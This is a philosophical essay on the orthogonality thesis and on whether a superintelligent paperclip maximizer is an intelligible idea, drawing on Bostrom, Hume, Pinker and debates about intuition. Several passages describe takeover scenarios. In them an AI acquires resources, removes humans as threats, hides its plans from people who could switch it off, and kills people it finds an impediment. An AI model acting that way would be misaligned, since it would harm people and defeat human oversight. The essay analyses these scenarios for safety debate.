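# Is It a Sound Objection That a Superintelligence With a Simple Goal Makes No Intuitive Sense?

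## Intelligence, goals and the claim that they can vary independently

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a machine that is far more intelligent than any person and whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined such a machine turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resisting any attempt to give it a different aim. Many people object that this makes no sense, because anything that intelligent would surely want something better. The strength of this objection depends on what one means by intelligence and goals, and on which of several claims about such machines it is meant to answer.

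### Intelligence and goals

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which could do only one thing. He also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no single person can but are much worse than a single person at others. The scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example. His list of the relevant fields includes scientific creativity, social skills and "general wisdom". The last is a problem because, if wisdom includes caring about the right things, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible by definition.

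Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) used a narrower, instrumental notion of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Bostrom illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be superb at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays, and that is the kind of skill Bostrom means by intelligence.

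Some philosophers prefer a richer meaning of "intelligent", in which nothing qualifies unless its goals are reasonable. They can use the word that way, but doing so doesn't change what a machine can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, makes this reply in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the reference site Arbital. He argues that if a system can build shells of solar collectors around stars, it matters little in practice whether anyone calls it intelligent.

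An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. In Bostrom's example, most people who fill in a tax return do so to stay out of trouble, not because they like tax returns. Similarly, a stationery company pursues paperclips for the money, and nobody finds that strange. People find the paperclip maximizer strange because it pursues paperclips for their own sake.

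The maximizer also pursues its goal single-mindedly, meaning that it acts on one final goal and has no other final goal to weigh against it. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* (LessWrong is a web forum where much of this discussion takes place) gives the exact condition that, whenever the agent has evaluated two actions, it prefers the one it expects to yield more paperclips. Even with poor information or too little time to think, the agent will never give up a paperclip for something else unless doing so brings more paperclips later.

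People seldom have one overriding goal. Bostrom describes human motivation as a mix of competing drives, plans and ideals in which there may be no top goal. Having a simple goal is also different from pursuing a goal single-mindedly. A stamp collector who loves her children has a simple goal but does not pursue it to the exclusion of others, while a machine devoted entirely to human flourishing would be single-minded about something very complicated.

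### The orthogonality thesis and its ancestor in Hume

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the standard statement of the view that intelligence and goals can vary independently. On this view, a mind at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles, where a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other.

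The phrase "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions, and he lists a few. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A system may not count as having a goal until the goal is properly connected to its decisions, which takes processing power. And an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not remain intelligent for long. None of these exceptions does much to rule out a superintelligence that makes paperclips. "In principle" limits the thesis to what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, might not be easy in practice, even for someone who had learned how to build the intelligence.

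The idea is much older than computers. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He thought reasoning either compares ideas, as arithmetic does, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such desire the total would not lead him to do anything. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move a person who is indifferent to both. So the impulse to act comes from what Hume called passion, which covers desires and emotions, and reason only directs it. He inferred that reason cannot oppose a passion either, since only a contrary impulse can.

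Another of Hume's arguments applies more directly to the paperclip maximizer. He held that desires, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world and so cannot be false. We may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work, but in both cases the fault lies in the judgment. Apart from these cases, Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He added that a trivial good may, in certain circumstances, produce a stronger desire than the greatest and most valuable enjoyment. On his account, a paperclip maximizer that mistook sand for steel would be making an error that reasoning could correct, but it would not be making an error in wanting paperclips.

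According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, interpreters disagree about whether Hume gave reason the modest practical role of finding means to people's ends or doubted that practical reason exists. On both readings, he denied that reason can evaluate those ends.

Hume's view is disputed, but the orthogonality thesis can hold without it. Bostrom points out that even if some beliefs, perhaps moral ones, motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a system might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. A system might even have a constitution so alien that it contained nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. Bostrom only sketches these possibilities, and a critic could contest each of them, but they show that refuting Hume's view would not be enough to refute the thesis.

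### Three claims that people run together

A person who defends "orthogonality" may be defending any of three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The possibility claim is that at least one possible mind combines superintelligence with a simple goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that places final value only on calculating the decimals of pi. One can accept the claim and still think that nobody will ever build such a mind, or that its design would have to be extremely contrived. Rejecting the claim is bolder, because the critic has to rule out every possible design.

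The no-extra-difficulty claim is that giving a superintelligence a simple or odd goal is no harder than giving it another goal that is equally easy to compute. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. He argues that if someone can plan that well for paperclips in return for money, a machine that pursues paperclips for their own sake can plan at least as well. Because of the condition about computing, the claim does not cover goals that no reward would help anyone achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or controlling a cryptographic code calculated from the quantum state of the whole universe.

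The claim that a goal like making paperclips adds no extra difficulty implies that a paperclip maximizer would not need any defect that also limited its intelligence, such as an inability to notice how pointless paperclips are. Yudkowsky applies the claim to keeping the goal as well, so it would count against the claim if a machine had special difficulty continuing to pursue paperclips or designing successors that would pursue them. It is less clear how close to zero the extra difficulty must be. In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposed to count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could think about 95 percent as efficiently as any other agent with equal resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter test, under which the gap must shrink toward zero as the systems become more sophisticated.

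The likelihood claim is that the superintelligences people actually build may well have simple goals. Whether this is true depends on engineers' methods and mistakes, and people can use "may well" for anything from one in twenty to nine in ten. Bostrom's 2003 example is a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, many readers thought Yudkowsky meant a machine whose makers had told it to manufacture paperclips. He has since explained that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human.

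Whatever is likely is possible, so refuting the possibility claim would also refute the likelihood claim. The reverse does not hold. Paperclip maximizers might be possible and no harder to build than other AIs, yet never appear, because nobody wants one and nobody builds one by mistake. Or a simple goal might be a real handicap, and engineers might produce an AI with one anyway because their methods happened to favor it. Bostrom goes beyond his thesis when he writes that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be true, and it would bear on the likelihood claim, but it is a separate claim about engineering, and he gives little argument for it.

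Readers who know some statistics may misread "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated" and conclude that a machine's intelligence gives no clue to its goals. Bostrom's statement doesn't imply this, because two things can be free to vary in principle and still go together in nearly every case we meet. Wealth and good housing, for example, usually go together, even though it is logically possible for a millionaire to sleep in a bus shelter.

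The labels "weak" and "strong" orthogonality are worse, because authors use them for different things. In Yudkowsky's Arbital article, the weak form is roughly the possibility claim and the strong form is the no-extra-cost claim. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, define them differently. Their strong thesis is that in any given environment more or less every pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible, and their weak thesis is that for more or less every pairing there is some environment that permits it. As counterexamples to the strong thesis, they describe machines among powerful rivals that rewrite their own goals so that others will believe their promises. They accept orthogonality in full for a machine with no serious rivals. Someone who knew only the Arbital definitions could easily misread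 the paper as a general refutation of the no-extra-cost claim, a mistake that descriptive names would prevent.

### Four senses of "simple"

"Simple" is also ambiguous. In one sense, a goal is simple if it can be stated briefly in English, but this shows little about how complex the goal is in other ways. "Make everyone happy" takes three words, while "make as many paperclips as possible" takes six. The first is so short because the speaker can rely on the listener to know what happiness is.

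A goal may also be simple in the sense that it is short to specify inside a machine's model of the world, but paperclips are less simple in this sense. On LessWrong's detailed definition, the maximizer's score is proportional to the number of seconds each paperclip lasts, added up over all paperclips in the lifetime of the universe. Somebody had to decide that duration counts, and that the trillionth paperclip counts as much as the first. The definition also doesn't define "paperclip", so it is unclear whether a clip qualifies if it is too weak to hold paper or too small to see. An office paperclip holds sheets of paper together, so a definition by function has to refer to paper and the people who file it. The Alignment Forum entry replaces the office paperclip with a molecular squiggle in the shape of a paperclip, which a machine could perhaps define by geometry alone.

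The length of a goal's specification also depends on the machine. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Keeping the reward high is a natural goal for that design, but the goal of filling the world with diamonds would be hard to specify in it at all.

A goal can also be simple in the sense that its subject is narrow, so that it concerns only one kind of thing. Making paperclips is clearly a narrow goal in this sense. The activities that serve a narrow goal can still be arbitrarily broad, and pursuing this one seriously would require mining, metallurgy and probably rocketry.

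Last, a goal may seem trivial to humans. Triviality is different from brevity or narrowness, because eliminating cancer is about as brief and narrow a goal as making paperclips, and nobody thinks it trivial. A trivial goal can also be very long, such as arranging the pebbles on a beach according to a ten-thousand-page table of positions. Calculating the decimals of pi is simple in all these senses. Making paperclips is short to state, narrow and trivial, but may not be short to specify.

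A goal counts as simple here if it can be stated in a few words and concerns one kind of thing. The other features matter because different people rely on different ones. The feeling that a superintelligence would never bother with paperclips comes mostly from their triviality, while Bostrom's remark that simple goals are easier to create is plausible only for goals that are short to specify. A goal could be trivial without being short to specify, or the reverse, so evidence about one kind of goal may not apply to the other.

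### What the example is for

According to the Alignment Forum, paperclips were an attractive example partly because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example counters the inference that a very intelligent machine would be kind. It also introduces what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar instrumental goals. Miller and colleagues compare this to guessing that a stranger values health and money without knowing what the stranger wants out of life. For a machine, Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping its final goal unchanged, improving its own thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. A calculator of pi and a maker of paperclips would both have reason to gather matter and energy and to remove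 threats, and humans are made of matter and may be threats. The danger comes from what the goal leaves out, so a complicated goal that ignored human welfare would serve the argument equally well. A modest target doesn't guarantee modest behavior either. Bostrom notes that a machine that had to make only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, as long as no other action had a higher expected score.

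## What the objection says and who makes it

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is probably the best-known person to make the objection. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that stories about paperclip machines are self-refuting. In his view, they require people who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can transmute elements and rewire brains but wreaks havoc because it misunderstands a simple request.

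Pinker's most direct statement about single goals appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, a short digest of his views. He describes a system that pursues a single goal, such as making paperclips, and is "oblivious" to everything else people care about, including their wish not to be turned into paperclips. He calls it "artificially stupid" and adds that no technologically sophisticated society would ever invent one and put it in charge. The first claim is about what counts as intelligence. The second is a forecast about engineers, and it could be right even if the first is wrong.

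The forecast seems to matter more in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Pinker, 2019), where Pinker called the threat "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismiss it. His critic, Torres, had complained that Pinker's list of these researchers included Stuart Russell, who does worry about badly designed systems, such as a machine with the single goal of maximizing paperclips. Pinker replied that Russell, in the same article, saw "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways people will manage the risks. This reply does not refute the possibility claim, because people would need to manage the risks only if they could arise.

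After the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* but stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximizer "that consumes our bodies as raw materials". He was objecting to the whole scenario, and the goal is only one part of it. Someone could accept that a superintelligence might aim only to make paperclips and still find the scenario preposterous, perhaps because people would switch the machine off in time.

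Some of Pinker's arguments don't concern goals. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as arguing that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that words like "bigger" are also vague at the margins, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. They disagree about whether superintelligence is a sensible idea. If Pinker were right, there would be no superintelligences, including paperclip maximizers, and nobody would need a separate argument about their goals.

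Alexander also wrote that he would like to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. In his November essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) uses that phrase as the first heading. Below it he quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The AI kills them because it finds people "too much of an impediment". An AI with a complicated final goal could have the same instrumental motive, so a defense of simple goals would not answer all of Pinker's disbelief.

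Two guests on *Doom Debates*, an interview show hosted by Liron Shapira, made the objection in 2026 without sharing Pinker's doubts about superintelligence. One of them writes under the name Lumpenspace and is an accelerationist, meaning he wants AI to advance quickly. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, he says of a future superintelligence, "What I know is that it will not have boring goals." When asked about a universe filled with tiny paperclips, he agrees that it would have no value but says it's "kind of obvious" that it won't happen, because it's boring.

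Lumpenspace thinks that as an agent becomes more intelligent, its goals increasingly become having more intelligence. He denies that a superintelligence would have a trivial goal, but "more intelligence" is still a simple one, since it takes two words to state and concerns one kind of thing. He also doesn't claim that a superintelligence would be good. He repeatedly rejects Shapira's suggestion that intelligence tends toward morality, and he puts the chance that no biological humans will remain at perhaps 30 percent. A machine that wanted as much intelligence as possible would still have reason to gather matter and energy for its computers, so his view offers little comfort to people who worry about the paperclip maximizer.

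The other guest, the exercise scientist Mike Israetel, also expects AI far beyond human ability. In Shapira's *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, Israetel describes a superintelligence that has read every book and is far wiser than any human. He finds it absurd that such a mind would look at its own model weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and conclude that it couldn't change its desire for paperclips. He says it would then have less control over its own thinking than humans, who are apes, get from the prefrontal cortex.

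### The objection as an argument

These people give different reasons, and some of them give hardly any. What they share is a sense that the idea is absurd on its face. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. It makes no intuitive sense that a superintelligence would pursue a simple goal single-mindedly.
2. What makes no intuitive sense is impossible or very improbable.
3. So a superintelligence that pursues a simple goal single-mindedly is impossible or very improbable.

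The argument is valid, which means the conclusion must be true if both premises are. It has the same form as "this can is on the bottom shelf, everything on the bottom shelf is out of date, so this can is out of date". Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

Few people would dispute the first premise, at least as a description of how the idea strikes many who hear it. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which links people's reactions to a claim about which machines can or will exist. That premise covers everything that makes no intuitive sense, in physics and mathematics as well as in the study of minds, so a single clear exception would refute it as stated. A defender can say instead that what makes no intuitive sense is usually improbable. The argument then no longer proves its conclusion, but it might still provide some evidence, and how much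 depends on how reliable intuitions about unfamiliar minds are.

The conclusion also combines two very different claims. "Impossible" contradicts the possibility claim, that such a mind could exist, while "very improbable" may contradict only the likelihood claim, that the superintelligences people actually build may well have simple goals. A speaker who retreats from the first to the second when pressed has given up a much stronger claim, though the weaker one may be all that a worried listener wanted to know about.

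Finally, the argument is valid only if "makes no intuitive sense" means the same thing in both premises. People use the phrase in at least four ways.

### What "makes no sense" can mean

Someone who raises this objection may mean that they can't picture such a mind. People differ in this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it no easier or harder to imagine an "empathetic" humanoid robot than a "psychopathic" one. The difficulty also depends on what a person tries to picture. It is hard to imagine how it would feel to care only about paperclips, and it may be impossible if such a mind would have no conscious experience.

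Imagining what the machine does is much easier, because it doesn't require imagining devotion. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong discussion that began around the time of Bostrom's 2012 paper, one commenter describes a machine that looks at all its possible actions and mechanically chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge, it might find a way to turn the whole world into a paperclip factory.

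Someone's inability to picture a superintelligence with a simple goal is a fact about that person, and it contradicts none of the three claims. At most, it is a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the possibility claim. Lumpenspace can't easily use even that reason, because he also tells Shapira that "we cannot predict how an ASI [artificial superintelligence] thinks". Shapira answers that one can predict that a strong chess player will win without predicting the moves. Lumpenspace replies that a mouse might similarly predict that a human would win at taking cheese. This is a fair warning against assuming that we know what a superintelligence would be trying to win. But the mouse also can't know that humans will never want anything a mouse would find dull, and we can't know that about a superintelligence either.

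"Makes no sense" can also mean that the idea contradicts itself, like a square circle. This would be the most damaging result, because all three claims would be false. Nobody could build such a machine, deliberately or by accident, whatever their resources. The second premise would also be true, since contradictory things can't exist. But the first premise would need a proof that "superintelligent" and "pursuing only paperclips" contradict each other, and a feeling of absurdity doesn't provide one.

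Pinker's phrase "artificially stupid" suggests such a conflict. In an exchange on Aaronson's blog, he proposed defining intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". His example was a basketball strategy that is intelligent if a team is trying to win and stupid if it is trying to lose. By that standard, melting down cars for wire is intelligent if one wants only paperclips. However, Pinker added that "attain a goal" is short for doing as well as possible at several goals, because different goals trade off against each other. If intelligence requires several goals, a system with only one isn't intelligent.

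But a paperclip maximizer would constantly face trade-offs. It would have to decide whether to use steel for clips today or for a factory that makes more clips later, and whether to expand quickly or avoid alarming people who could still stop it. One final goal creates many instrumental goals that compete for the same resources, and balancing them takes the skill Pinker has in mind. If he means that an intelligent system must have several *final* goals, his definition assumes what his argument was supposed to show.

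The word "oblivious" has a similar problem, because it can mean not knowing or not caring. A machine that didn't know that people object to being turned into paperclips would be stupid, since their resistance would take it by surprise. But a machine could also know that they object, give their objection no weight, and plan around their resistance.

The LessWrong commenter has heard the same argument in conversation. People tell him that his machine "would not be truly intelligent" but grant that it could be very dangerous because it is so efficient. Their only remaining objection is to calling it intelligent.

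A third person may mean that no mind they know has a single simple goal. This is probably true of the people they know, whose motives are mixed, as Bostrom observes. It bears mainly on the likelihood claim, because if every mind we have met has many goals, we have some reason to expect the same of the next one. That reason is stronger if the next one will come about in a similar way. An animal that cared only about collecting shiny stones would soon starve, so evolution would tend to leave us with animals that care about several things. This would be true even if an engineer could easily build a stone-collecting machine. Unless we had reason to think that having one goal makes a mind less capable, the pattern would not count against the claim that a simple goal is no harder to give a superintelligence than another goal that is equally easy to compute.

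This kind of evidence can't refute the possibility claim. Before there were chess computers, every known strong chess player could also hold a conversation, but Deep Blue later played strong chess without being able to converse. Aaronson thinks it possible, and even likely, that an AI would pursue its goals so differently from humans that comparing it to any type of person, even a psychopath, wouldn't be useful. If he is right, known minds are also poor evidence about the likelihood claim.

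Lastly, someone may mean that paperclips would be a foolish thing to want. Almost everyone agrees, including both Lumpenspace and Shapira. But this contradicts none of the three claims unless we also assume that a superintelligence would want only what is worth wanting, which would make the possibility claim false. Hume denied that assumption, and the foolishness of wanting paperclips does not support it.

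Lumpenspace's word "boring" seems to supply the missing step, because boredom moves people to stop what they are doing. It can do this because people want variety as well as whatever they are working on. A machine that got bored with paperclips would already have a second final goal, or something very like one, and a paperclip maximizer by definition has only one. The maximizer would still have an instrumental reason to explore, since some discoveries would let it make more paperclips. This is a reply to the argument that any superintelligence would need a liking for novelty, perhaps because a mind without curiosity would never learn enough.

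The bare objection is strongest when it means that no mind we know of is like that. The first premise is then roughly true, and the second has some support if it is only that such a superintelligence is improbable. On the other readings, one of the two premises has little support. If the objection means that the idea is contradictory, the first premise needs a proof that nobody has given. If it means that we can't imagine such a mind, or that we think little of paperclips as a goal, the first premise is easy to establish, but it is weak evidence about what a machine would want.

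### Replies that give a reason

Many people who say that the paperclip maximizer makes no sense have a further argument in mind. One test is whether their point would still stand if they found the machine easy to imagine. Lumpenspace's "it's boring" mostly wouldn't, but Israetel's point would, because he gives a reason why the goal might not last. He argues that a mind that wise could inspect the desire and change it. Whether it would have any motive to do so is a separate question.

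The LessWrong discussion opens with a different reason, posed as a question that its author finds annoyingly common: why wouldn't such a clever machine "figure out the right thing to do anyway"? The questioner assumes that there is a right thing to do, that intelligence helps to find it, and that whoever finds it will do it. One participant disputes an earlier part of this reasoning, saying that humans can't reliably tell right from wrong either. Another jokingly asks how good a chess computer would have to be before it started trying to feed the hungry. This joke challenges the last assumption, although a defender could fairly answer that a chess computer has no information about the hungry, whereas a superintelligence would know a great deal about them.

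Other arguments concern the people who build AI and the methods they use. Pinker says that no sophisticated society would invent and empower such a system, and a related argument holds that training doesn't tend to produce single simple goals. If either is right, it weakens the claim that such a system is likely, but not the claim that it is possible. The arguments from self-revision and moral discovery are broader, because they would apply even to a machine whose makers had deliberately given it the goal of making paperclips.

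### Would it know what its makers meant?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that a superintelligence would not misunderstand its instructions in elementary ways, because working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence and not an extra that engineers might forget to install. Any listener with common sense knows that a person who asks for paperclips doesn't want everyone dead. He writes that a robot responds to "kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy. On this view, a machine able to turn the planet into paperclips would also understand that nobody had asked it to.

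A LessWrong user called Dmytry gives a more precise version in the same discussion. To do the damage in the story, the machine must understand language well enough to make real paperclips, rather than put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and announce that there are infinitely many. Yet it must fail to understand that the speaker wants only as many clips as they can use, and doesn't want clips the size of a quark. Dmytry concludes that the story needs "a very narrow range of bad understandings". This is a good argument against one version of the story, in which a machine causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally, because it would be odd for a machine to make that mistake and no other serious mistakes about language.

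Dmytry also argues that a machine whose goal is defined by something inside itself, such as the reading on a counter, could more easily tamper with the counter than make paperclips. Other participants dispute this and sketch programs that would not tamper. But even if Dmytry is right, the reading on a counter is at least as simple and trivial a goal as making paperclips. His point would count against the paperclip example but support the broader idea that a highly capable machine could pursue something pointless.

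The usual reply to Pinker is that understanding an intention is different from being motivated by it. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole may know exactly what the legislature meant, and probably has to know it to see where the wording falls short. A swindler has to understand very well what his victims want. Neither has misunderstood anything, so explaining the intention again would change nothing. In the same way, a superintelligence could know that its makers never wanted the world turned into paperclips and simply take this into account in its plans, since it implies that they would try to switch it off if they discovered what it was doing.

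Pinker could answer that lawyers and swindlers have interests of their own, whereas a machine has only the goals that people give it. His argument works if the machine's goal is to do what people mean, because it will then behave better as it understands them better. But intelligence alone doesn't supply that goal. In Bostrom's example, the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and in Yudkowsky's later version, the machine's internal processes converge on a goal that nobody chose. In both cases the machine ends up with the wrong goal without having misread a request, so reading the request better wouldn't correct the goal.

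Understanding could still make the makers' job easier, because a machine that understands people well already contains a detailed description of what they want. Its makers might be able to use that description to set its goal instead of writing their own. If they can do this reliably, the likelihood claim becomes much weaker. But this is an engineering problem, and they could fail to solve it even if the machine understands them well.

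## How much an intuition about unfamiliar minds is worth

The objection's second premise, that whatever makes no intuitive sense is impossible or very improbable, is false as a general rule. There are exactly as many even numbers as whole numbers, because you can pair each whole number with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6) and leave no number of either kind without a partner. Most people find this absurd because the even numbers leave out every odd one. Most people also find it absurd that flying a clock around the world changes the time it shows. In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world on airliners, and the time on them ended up differing from that on clocks left behind by roughly the amount Einstein's theory of relativity predicts.

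An objector doesn't need the general rule, though, because an intuition that is sometimes wrong can still be good evidence, as a smoke alarm is. The strength of the objection depends on how far this particular feeling of absurdity should change anyone's mind.

### The case for trusting an intuition

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a principle that gives the objection some initial support. As he explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, if something seems true to a person who has no reason to doubt it, that person has at least some justification for believing it. A man who seems to see a squirrel outside his window has some justification for believing that one is there. The principle also covers intuitions, Huemer's term for what seems true when we merely think about it, such as that nothing can be completely blue and red at the same time.

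If it seems to people that no superintelligence could care only about paperclips, then on this view they have some justification for believing it, even without an argument. It would be unfair to require them to prove first that their intuitions are reliable because, as Huemer points out, one could demand the same of the proof, and then of the proof of that proof. He also argues that every belief that is a serious candidate for being justified rests in the end on how something seems to someone, so if appearances never justified anything, nobody could be justified in believing that they don't. The philosopher Laurence BonJour answers that perhaps some appearances justify beliefs and others don't. That may be right, but a critic of the objection would still need a reason to put this intuition among those that don't.

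Under this principle, however, an intuition provides only "some" justification. Huemer adds that a belief with extremely serious practical consequences may need more support before anyone acts on it. This matters for anyone who would stop worrying about superintelligence because the paperclip story sounds silly. The principle also doesn't help people who merely fail to picture such a machine, since failing to picture something is different from its seeming impossible. Nor does it help people who are inclined to reject the idea because they want it to be false.

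The objector can also appeal to experience, because people often know more than they can put into words. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers then went through particular incidents with them and found a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who dismissed the nurses for having no argument would have made a bad mistake.

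For the same reason, it doesn't count for much against Lumpenspace that he can say little more than that paperclips are boring. He may be responding to a pattern he can't describe. Everyone has a lifetime of practice at guessing what other people want and finding out whether they guessed right. If someone with that much practice finds a goal implausible, they may have noticed something nobody has yet turned into an argument.

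### When intuitive judgment is reliable

Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper expecting to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. But they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

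Both conditions follow from Herbert Simon's account of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A chess master sees a good move because he has memorized 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play. A nurse recognizes a sick infant much as a small child recognizes a dog. People can recognize a pattern only if it exists and, except by luck, only if they have had the chance to learn it.

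A person can meet one condition but not the other. Someone who picks stocks soon finds out whether the price went up, but there are probably no public cues to learn, because if there were, the price would already reflect them. Fires follow regular patterns, but a fire commander may never have faced a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly damaged heat shielding. His sense of how long the building will stand is then much less reliable, although it may feel the same to him.

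Most of us meet both conditions fairly well when we judge other people. Nobody meets the second for superintelligence, because no one has met one, guessed what it wanted and then learned whether the guess was right. We don't know whether the first condition holds. There may well be regular connections between how engineers build such a machine and what it ends up wanting, but nobody has observed them, so they can't have trained anyone's intuition.

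Long practice with people might even mislead us. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His hunches kept coming true, which gave him more reason to trust them. We don't cause the clever people we meet to want several things, but meeting them also strengthens our belief that any clever mind would, without testing that belief on machines. We would see the same pattern in people whether or not it held for machines.

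Expertise in human minds doesn't guarantee good intuitions about unfamiliar ones. Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Experts also find it hard to see where their skill ends. So Pinker may be excellent at judging human motives but poor at judging what a machine would want. An AI engineer who can predict how next month's model will behave may be no better than Pinker at predicting a superintelligence.

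Strong conviction isn't a sign of skill either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Feedback from the training school indicated that his assessments had almost no validity, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. So when Lumpenspace calls it "kind of obvious" that a superintelligence won't fill the universe with paperclips, that confidence isn't evidence for the claim.

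An objector could reply that these conditions apply only to judgments about how things will turn out. Nobody needs practice and feedback to see that nothing is completely blue and red at once, and perhaps a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is just as plainly impossible. But nobody has shown that the idea contradicts itself, and intuitions also fail on questions that we can settle by thinking. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get it wrong, as do about 90 percent at some less selective ones.

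Pinker forecasts that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge. This forecast is about people rather than unfamiliar minds, but it predicts how institutions will handle a new technology over many years, and Kahneman and Klein don't trust long-range forecasts of this sort. They cite Philip Tetlock's study of experts who predicted political and economic events, in which highly educated and experienced specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers over the long term.

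### How to measure the strength of an intuition

An intuition that fails these conditions might still be worth something. One can estimate how much with the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the observation is that a person has a certain intuition. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid the intuition is.

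Suppose, for illustration, that a chess master senses a loss in 90 percent of the moves that do lose and 10 percent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. If we thought beforehand that a move was equally likely to lose or not, his feeling that it loses raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, and the probability from 50 percent to 90 percent. We should then probably look for another move, even if he can't explain what is wrong with this one.

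Someone who finds a superintelligence with a simple goal absurd would very probably find it absurd even if it were possible, because it is so unlike any mind they know. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of this reaction is 95 percent if such a mind is impossible and 90 percent if it is possible. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who started at 50 percent should now put the probability that such a mind is impossible at about 51 percent.

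The chess master's feeling needn't be stronger than this person's. It is better evidence because he usually wouldn't have it if the move were sound. We could also check his figures by showing him a few hundred positions and counting. We can't test intuitions about superintelligence this way, so the second pair of figures is only a guess.

An objector should therefore dispute the 90 percent figure. People don't find every strange thing absurd. They accept that a thermostat has only one job, and they can enjoy a novel about an intelligent ocean. If only 60 percent of people would find the machine absurd even if it were possible, their reaction would raise our confidence that it is impossible from 50 percent to about 61 percent. If only 30 percent would, our confidence would rise to about 76 percent. The argument depends on how likely people would be to react this way even if such minds were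 possible, and that depends on where the reaction comes from.

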